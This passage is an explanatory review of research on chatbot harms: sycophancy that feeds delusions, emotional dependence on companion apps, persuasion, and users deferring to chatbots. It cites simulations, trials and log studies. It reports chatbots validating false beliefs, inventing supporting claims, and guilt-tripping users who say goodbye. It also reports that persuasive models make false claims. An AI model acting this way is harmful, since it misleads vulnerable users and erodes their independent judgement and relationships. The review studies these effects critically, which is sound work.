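The user is unsure about a question with two answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50% for each. In every round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. It then reports one claim to her, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated,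 even if it has to invent it.

The researchers varied the probability that the chatbot would be sycophantic in a given round, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer. Because the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, each claim shifts her odds by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more misleading claims than truthful ones multiply her odds by about 130, enough to raise her confidence in the false answer from 50% to over 99%.

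This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, and it happened in half of all conversations when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. The simulated chatbot supports whatever she said last, without aiming to convince her of anything in particular. If chance tilts her towards the false answer, she voices it more often and receives more support for it. A chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to her opinion, misled her less often than the sycophantic one.

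Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even when vaccines are safe, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts suggests they are not. A truthful chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact can therefore support her false opinion 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. The timeline of missed meetings that the chatbot made for the office worker could have misled her in this way even if every entry was accurate.

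The simulated user described so far reasons perfectly but wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its responses. She ended up with false beliefs far less often, but when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic, she still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious and she discounted it. A chatbot that selected true facts to support her view misled her more than one that made facts up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as sycophancy. Suspicion has not always protected real users either. Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery, suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

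But the effect on this better-informed user must be small. If she starts at 50% and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The large effects in the simulation depend on misplaced trust. A small effect could still matter to a provider with hundreds of millions of users.

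In the simulation, the chatbot is also the user's only source of evidence. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which sycophantic feedback above a critical level strengthens the user's existing view, but strong enough genuine evidence can reverse it. The office worker had another source of evidence, her sister, until she stopped phoning her.

An experiment supports the basic mechanism for ordinary beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. Of the participants shown sequences from a random list, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those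 whose chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to choose. The chatbot without instructions also raised participants' confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Random assignment makes the difference in discovery rates good evidence of cause and effect, but the task was a five-minute number puzzle, which is very different from a delusion.

### What 185 accounts can establish

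*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger group in less detail. It analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Two clinically experienced raters coded each report, and a third settled disagreements.

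Clear descriptions of delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 reports. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Fifty of the 102 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs, while only three of all 185 reports mentioned a chatbot challenging them. The consequences included social isolation in 57% of the reports, hospital admission in 21% and job loss in 17%, and four reports described a death by suicide. Among the 64 people whose length of use was known, the median was 12 months.

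These accounts come from people who looked for somewhere to report harm. They help show what such harm looks like and how severe it can become, and Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning signal. They cannot show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many users had similar conversations and came to no harm. The figure of 50 out of 102 also does not mean that chatbots validate delusions about half the time, since a person filling in a short form may not have mentioned validation. The study is not fully independent of the chat-log research, because both recruited through the same support group.

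Many of the people in these reports were already vulnerable. Among those who wrote about themselves, 55% reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 8% a psychotic disorder. The overall figure for previous diagnoses, 32%, is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends had no question about them.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions or only give them a subject

Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. In 1919, Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later became part of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots might play the same role, and cite Carlbring and Andersson, who argue that AI psychosis is not a new threat. On this view, someone who comes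 to believe that ChatGPT is sending them secret messages would have become ill anyway, and in an earlier decade would have believed the messages came from the radio. A more sceptical chatbot might not have helped, since directly contradicting a delusion often fails.

Mehta and colleagues tested a version of this view by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from their model. The model then fitted the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom), so the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next message even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not establish that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. A user entering a manic episode might steer the chatbot into grand theories and then write still grander messages as the episode progressed. The chatbot's messages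 would then predict the user's even if they had no effect on them. The logs also lack a comparison group of people who had similar conversations without becoming delusional.

Influence is more plausible with chatbots than with radio, because a chatbot can respond to one person's theory and develop it for hours. A chatbot could also worsen a delusion it did not start. Many people hold odd beliefs without being ill, and clinicians look at how strongly someone holds a belief, how much it preoccupies them and how much distress it causes. A chatbot could increase all three in someone already vulnerable. For a provider deciding whether to withdraw a model version, this effect matters more than where the belief began.

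The clearest evidence would come from comparing versions of a chatbot. Providers could follow the groups in their A/B tests for months and count new cases of serious delusion. If chatbots only supply the subject matter of delusions, the number of new cases should be the same in each group. If sycophancy makes delusions worse, the more sycophantic version should produce more severe cases. Because such cases are rare, the groups would have to be very large.

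A provider could also test a protective measure in a randomized trial. When a conversation shows warning signs, the provider would randomly decide whether to remove the chatbot's earlier delusional messages from the text the chatbot receives. If removing them made users less convinced of their beliefs, that would be direct evidence that the chatbot's self-influence is a cause. Tests with simulated users, such as DelusionEval, can measure how the chatbot's responses change, but not the effect on a real person.

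Health records could also help show whether chatbots merely replace older themes in delusions. If they do, more patients should have delusions about AI while the total number of new psychosis cases stays the same. Timing alone is harder to interpret. In the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's cross-chat memory in April. But chatbot use was also growing, and the project's website began collecting reports in August, when people would have remembered recent experiences best. OpenAI also withdrew the update before the end of April, so it was unavailable for most of that period.

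## How emotional dependence develops over weeks

Emotional dependence is easier to study experimentally than delusion because researchers can ethically ask volunteers to talk to a chatbot every day for a month and measure how attached they become. Some experiments also randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot.

### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Dependence begins when attachment to a chatbot comes at the expense of something else, as when the office worker stopped phoning her sister. Heavy use or attachment alone is not enough, since someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot may be using it to write a novel, and a person can be fond of a chatbot and still see friends as often as before.

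Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to make this distinction precise enough to apply to transcripts. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings, which they don't consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They treat relational harm separately, as an adverse outcome of the relationship with the AI, such as distress or lost confidence. Signs of overreliance and visible harm can each occur without the other.

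The researchers compiled 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance from earlier research. They looked for these in 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used the AI companion apps Character.AI or Replika. Three to five annotators read each history and labelled its messages in context, and the researchers kept a label if most of the annotators agreed on it. Before the annotators discussed their differences, their median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

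At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories but in only 10% of users' messages, and five histories contained 61% of the labelled messages. The annotators found harm in 12 histories. The 63% probably overstates how common dependence was, because 62% of the labels marked users sharing details of their private lives or treating the AI as a genuine companion, and either could be ordinary attachment. The plainest signs of dependence were very rare. The annotators recorded five instances of users expressing no need to talk to other people and one case of compulsive return to the chatbot.

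The researchers also tested whether three open-weight models could reproduce the labels. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up passed their threshold, which included an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found). No set-up passed for compulsive return or not needing other people, which no model ever found. We can infer little from so few examples about how well models would do with more, but these are the behaviours a provider would most want to detect.

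Even the passing scores come from test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the actual histories, about 1.4% of users' messages expressed emotional dependence. A detector with 80% precision and 80% recall on such a test, slightly better than the best result for emotional dependence, would wrongly flag 5% of the messages that didn't express it. At those rates, among 10,000 messages from the actual histories, it would correctly flag about 112 and wrongly flag about 490, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. The real proportion may be higher, because the researchers chose messages with other signs of overreliance for half of the test's negative examples.

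These histories are also less useful for studying change over time than their total length suggests. Of the 63 users whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering only a few hours.

### A possible sequence

Research on companion apps suggests a sequence of steps by which attachment could turn into dependence. First, the chatbot provides comfort when other people are unavailable. For example, an office worker gets a sympathetic answer at eleven at night, when her sister is asleep. Because that went well, she tells the chatbot more about herself. Its replies then draw on what she has said, so they fit her situation better than advice from a friend who has heard half the story. She comes back the next evening, and later for smaller troubles. To make time for these conversations, she first gives up her calls to her sister. With fewer people to talk to, she values the chatbot's comfort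 more, and the cycle repeats.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and it is weakest for the last one, the displacement of other people.

### The OpenAI–MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers in 2025. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues), reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for 28 days. The researchers asked them to talk to it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: daily personal prompts, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for; daily non-personal prompts, such as how historical events shaped technology; or topics of the participant's own choosing. This made nine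 groups of about 109 people each.

The outcomes came from four questionnaires. The last column of the table gives the regression coefficient for daily time spent with the chatbot. A positive number means that people who spent more time with it each day tended to score higher at the end.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | start of study | +0.03 |
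| Socialising with people | 0–5 | start of study | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | end of week 1 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | end of week 1 | +0.04 |

Longer use was associated with worse results on all four measures. Among the heaviest users, the changes in dependence, problematic use and socialising were statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomised the chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both use the chatbot more and grow lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards. The link with problematic use is also partly true by definition,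 since that scale measures excessive use.

The randomised comparisons gave different results. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than those who used text, with coefficients for dependence of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (+0.03) but slightly less dependent (−0.06).

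These results are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the chatbot's form affected. Participants talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If a voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of its effect. The results therefore compare people who talk for equally long, but a provider that switched everyone to the engaging voice would probably lengthen their conversations too.

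The study also can't show how much dependence developed in the first week, because the researchers took their baseline reading after seven days. The average at that point was 1.45 out of 5, so most people had little dependence. The results cover only the 39% of the 2,539 recruits who completed the study.

The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, adds a survey of 4,076 ordinary users, who answered a pop-up questionnaire in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 were power users, who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The other 2,333 came from a random sample of the feature's users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority of either group held these views.

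Automated classifiers found clearer differences in the conversations. Most power users rarely or never showed a given emotional sign, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months. The signs mostly held steady or declined, but a small minority of users showed them increasingly often. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

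### Chatbots that seek a relationship

A stronger test changes the chatbot's behaviour and holds everything else constant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtract to make it avoid one. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and cold.

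The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 UK adults to versions of the chatbot set to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

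The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Every outcome is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Found it engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
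| Relied on it between sessions or acted on its advice | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.9 points a week over the same month, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it does not show a steady build-up.

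Kirk and colleagues describe this combination as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and regard it as an early signal of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person develops the pattern. When people also discuss emotional topics instead of policy, the figure is one in 11. This definition of dependence is loose because it considers only the direction of change, so a participant who liked the chatbot slightly less each week and felt slightly sadder at parting would count.

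The trial supports some steps of the sequence better than others. The evidence for comfort is good. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the avoiding ones, although this benefit shrank over the month. Self-disclosure also grew with repetition. People who discussed emotional topics felt 4.2 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who discussed policy after one week, and 9.3 points more comfortable after four weeks.

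Personalised replies mattered much less than the sequence implies. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on how attached they became. The warmer versions seemed more personalised even without memory. The chatbot's manner may therefore matter more than what it knows about the user, though four weeks of short chats gave the chatbot little to remember.

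Return visits are harder to judge because Kirk and colleagues scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend. Participants' stronger intention to seek AI companionship suggests some would have come back anyway. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, participants could talk for as long as they liked, and those with the engaging voice spent about 40% longer with the chatbot than those using text.

Emotional topics increased reliance in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, while personal prompts slightly reduced dependence in the OpenAI–MIT trial. The comparison groups may partly explain this apparent conflict. One reliance question asked whether participants had acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information, and people who spent the week debating government policy had little advice to act on.

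Attachment peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5, and the maximum setting put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so a provider could increase attachment by making such a model moderately warmer. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of sycophancy, because the vector used to adjust warmth also raised sycophancy in the researchers' tests, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5.

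Neither trial that looked for displacement established it. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between users of warm and cold versions of a chatbot in social health, a measure that combined loneliness and social connection. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a fairly large difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives, but that measure included both helpful and harmful effects.

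The accounts of displacement come mostly from people who already believe they have a problem. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The language models they used classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependence or displaced relationships. These posts show that some people experience their chatbot use this way, but those people are also more likely to join such communities.

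### When a user tries to leave

Some companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on popular companion apps, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion responded with one of six tactics to prolong the conversation. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something interesting they had yet to reveal.

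In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the effect. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay someone's departure, but not that the delay leads to dependence over weeks, and for some people it may make dependence less likely.

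The tactic probably reaches heavy users most often. De Freitas and colleagues analysed real conversations on three platforms and found that between 12% and 23% contained a farewell, but the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. This is one of the few parts of the problem that a per-response rate could capture, because a grader can recognise a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye from that message and the one before it.

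### Evidence of benefit

Many people turn to chatbots because they are lonely, and some of them feel better. De Freitas and colleagues describe earlier research in which 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over one week. The researchers concluded that such conversations can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether people start to see less of their friends.

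In the OpenAI–MIT trial, average loneliness fell very slightly over four weeks (a coefficient of −0.02), but so did socialising. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have produced both changes. Among people who were already highly dependent after the first week, those who used the engaging voice chatbot finished less dependent than those who used text. A chatbot can work against displacement as well as contribute to it. Using classifiers, Fang and colleagues found that an average of 23% of the text chatbot's messages reminded users of the value of human connection.

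Kirk and colleagues found that the improvement in mood did not last. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions had almost identical emotional health (estimated difference zero, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). A lasting advantage for the warmer versions is therefore unlikely in this population. The result does not show that chatbots do no good, because both groups used one. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Since the researchers did not randomise that last comparison, it only hints that a month of emotional conversation is more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

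Trials that randomly assign people to use a chatbot may also understate its benefit to those who would seek one out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) argues that AI support has an advantage only for people who choose it, although it shifts preferences even among those who don't.

Comfort and possible harm can also occur in the same relationship. One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told her chatbot that she would always be grateful for its help through some of the hardest times in her life. The chatbot had also encouraged her to seek support from people, but the annotators found signs of dependency in her conversations. A provider that treated every sign of attachment as a failure would count her gratitude against the chatbot.

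### How soon effects appear

The time at which an effect appears in a trial depends partly on when the researchers first look for it. The earliest results are as follows:

| Effect | When researchers first looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer chatbot is more engaging | first session | present immediately |
| Users see a warmer chatbot more as a friend | end of week 1 | present, then stable |
| Emotional topics increase reliance | end of week 1 | 7.2 points, rising to 10.1 by week 4 |
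| Warmer chatbot increases interest in future AI companionship | one month | present after daily use, absent after one session |
| Warmer chatbot, or any companion chatbot, harms social health | week 3 or 4 | no significant effect |

The signs of attachment seen by the end of week 1 could have begun at any time that week. This timing is consistent with earlier research, cited by Guingrich and Graziano, which found that people need about a week of regular contact to form a relationship with a chatbot. Interest in future companionship takes between one session and four weeks to change. The trials give no upper limit on how long it takes to develop dependence that displaces other people. Such dependence may take months, affect too few people to show up in an average, or not result from this kind of use at all.

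Calendar time may also be the wrong measure for heavy users. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes of conversation, which someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours at a stretch can reach in one evening. If dependence grows with the amount of conversation, such a person could show within days the effects that took the trial's participants a month. Even the heaviest user would need weeks if dependence grows instead with habit and with nights on which the user might have phoned someone else. No trial has yet tested this by varying the length and number of sessions separately. A provider that surveyed its users every week could reasonably expect the first signs of attachment after about one week and a change in their intentions within about four, but it would have to continue the surveys for longer to learn whether users had withdrawn from other people.

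## How persuasion and deference shift a user's judgement

A survey about attachment would not show how the office worker's opinion of her colleagues had changed. The chatbot could have persuaded her by giving reasons she found convincing, such as the timeline of missed meetings. Persuasion of this kind changes a particular belief. She could also have begun to defer to the chatbot, asking it whether a colleague is hostile or what to write to her manager instead of weighing the reasons herself. Deference changes how she forms her beliefs, and she may need fewer reasons the next time.

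Researchers have studied persuasion mainly through experiments and deference mainly through records of real conversations.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human persuader or a frontier model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

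| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinions by about 13 points in conversations that typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

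The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The models did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly human length and speed. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

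Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade. Nobody told the office worker's chatbot to turn her against her department, but it may not have needed an instruction to do so. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when the model was not instructed to persuade them, and the direction and size of the shift depended on the model's stance.

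A change in someone's opinion also does not predict what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation's effect on attitudes was uncorrelated with its effect on behaviour. In one of its experiments, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds but the worst way to get them to act. Other approaches can strongly affect behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose one of five books. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across five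 conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can also argue people out of false beliefs. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points, while a control group's fell by 1.4. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% finished below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A single reply written for the individual participant also produced a large reduction, so the effect did not depend on a long exchange.

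Such corrections can last. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed participants for two months. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others showing that models can convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Dialogue with a model seems able to either weaken or strengthen such beliefs, which fits the finding that the number of claims matters more than their accuracy.

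A provider that measured persuasion only by how far users' beliefs moved would count talking someone out of a conspiracy theory as a harm. To avoid this, it would have to know which beliefs were false, and it can't know that for most personal questions, such as whether the office worker's colleagues dislike her.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The office worker's chatbot mostly agreed with her. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such agreement is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer of every selected post to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

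The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic chatbot, and half used a version that endorsed users' actions much less often. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In another experiment, 804 people read an invented conflict and a single reply, and the effects were larger, at about 2 points and 1.5 points. In both experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person less often, which may help explain why users felt less need to make amends.

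These experiments compared replies that agreed with the person to replies that came closer to disagreeing. In the reading experiment, the alternative reply took the community's view that the person was wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery making them surer.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a better baseline for judging the effect of flattery: a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When 1,099 people discussed a conflict once, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, or become less able to see that person's point of view. Flattery alone may therefore distort judgement less than the experiments by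 Cheng and colleagues suggest.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group used none. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations of at least seven turns about situations in which they were considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than users of the challenging one, but they were not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one, and their intellectual humility was no lower.

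Participants generally preferred to take a personal problem to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. The change in preference was linked to feeling understood, not to feeling more certain. People may therefore begin to rely on a chatbot's judgement even if it hasn't convinced them of anything in particular.

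### Handing over decisions

The largest study of deference in real use comes mostly from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

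| Potential for distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality: the user may form false beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement: the user lets Claude judge what is right | The user regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Action: the user lets Claude make value-laden decisions | The user regularly delegates some important decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

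The second and third rows describe deference. The first is closer to persuasion and overlaps with the reinforcement of delusions.

Deferring to a chatbot is often reasonable. Sharma and colleagues compare it to relying on a doctor, who strongly influences a patient's decisions but usually in the patient's interest. They also don't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to understand the world or live by their values. By this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS isn't disempowered.

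A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each potential distortion in the rest. It also checked for four circumstances that might increase the risk: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence on it for everyday functioning, and personal vulnerability. It then described the behaviour, and the system grouped and summarised these descriptions so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

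Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Reality distortion most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, as in the office worker's conversations about her colleagues.

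Users who deferred to Claude often asked it for a script. Some asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, then returned for the next one. A few later wrote that a message had not sounded like them and that they regretted sending it. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values on Claude's advice in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because most people who regret a decision don't go back and tell the chatbot.

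These signs are so rare that false alarms by the grading model could also account for much of these figures, and the validation is not precise enough to rule this out. More than 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating in all but the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

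Sharma and colleagues calculated rates per session instead of per response, but for privacy reasons the grader examined each transcript separately, so it could not follow a user from one week to the next. They therefore cannot use their data to test their argument that small instances of disempowerment compound over time.

### The rise during 2025 and the users' ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

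This increase roughly followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May. A change in the models could explain it, but the rise continued for several months, while a new model's behaviour changes on the day of its release. Users also started to discuss more personal subjects, but this cannot fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to disclose their problems as they got used to Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improved, fewer users would have had a reason to complain about a wrong answer or broken code, so personal conversations would have made up more of the rated sample even if they were no more common overall. The data cannot separate these explanations. They follow a changing population of conversations, so the same rise could occur without any user becoming more deferential.

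Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and a user who has come to believe something false has no reason to mark the conversation down. Ratings were well below average only where users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

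Ratings of this kind can affect later models, and OpenAI used them as a training signal for its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training would have a similar effect. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite deference, then used a preference model to select among them. A preference model predicts which response people would prefer, and helps steer training. The selected responses were about as disempowering as the average response. Such training might not make the problem worse, but it would not correct it.

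### Whether the effects add up

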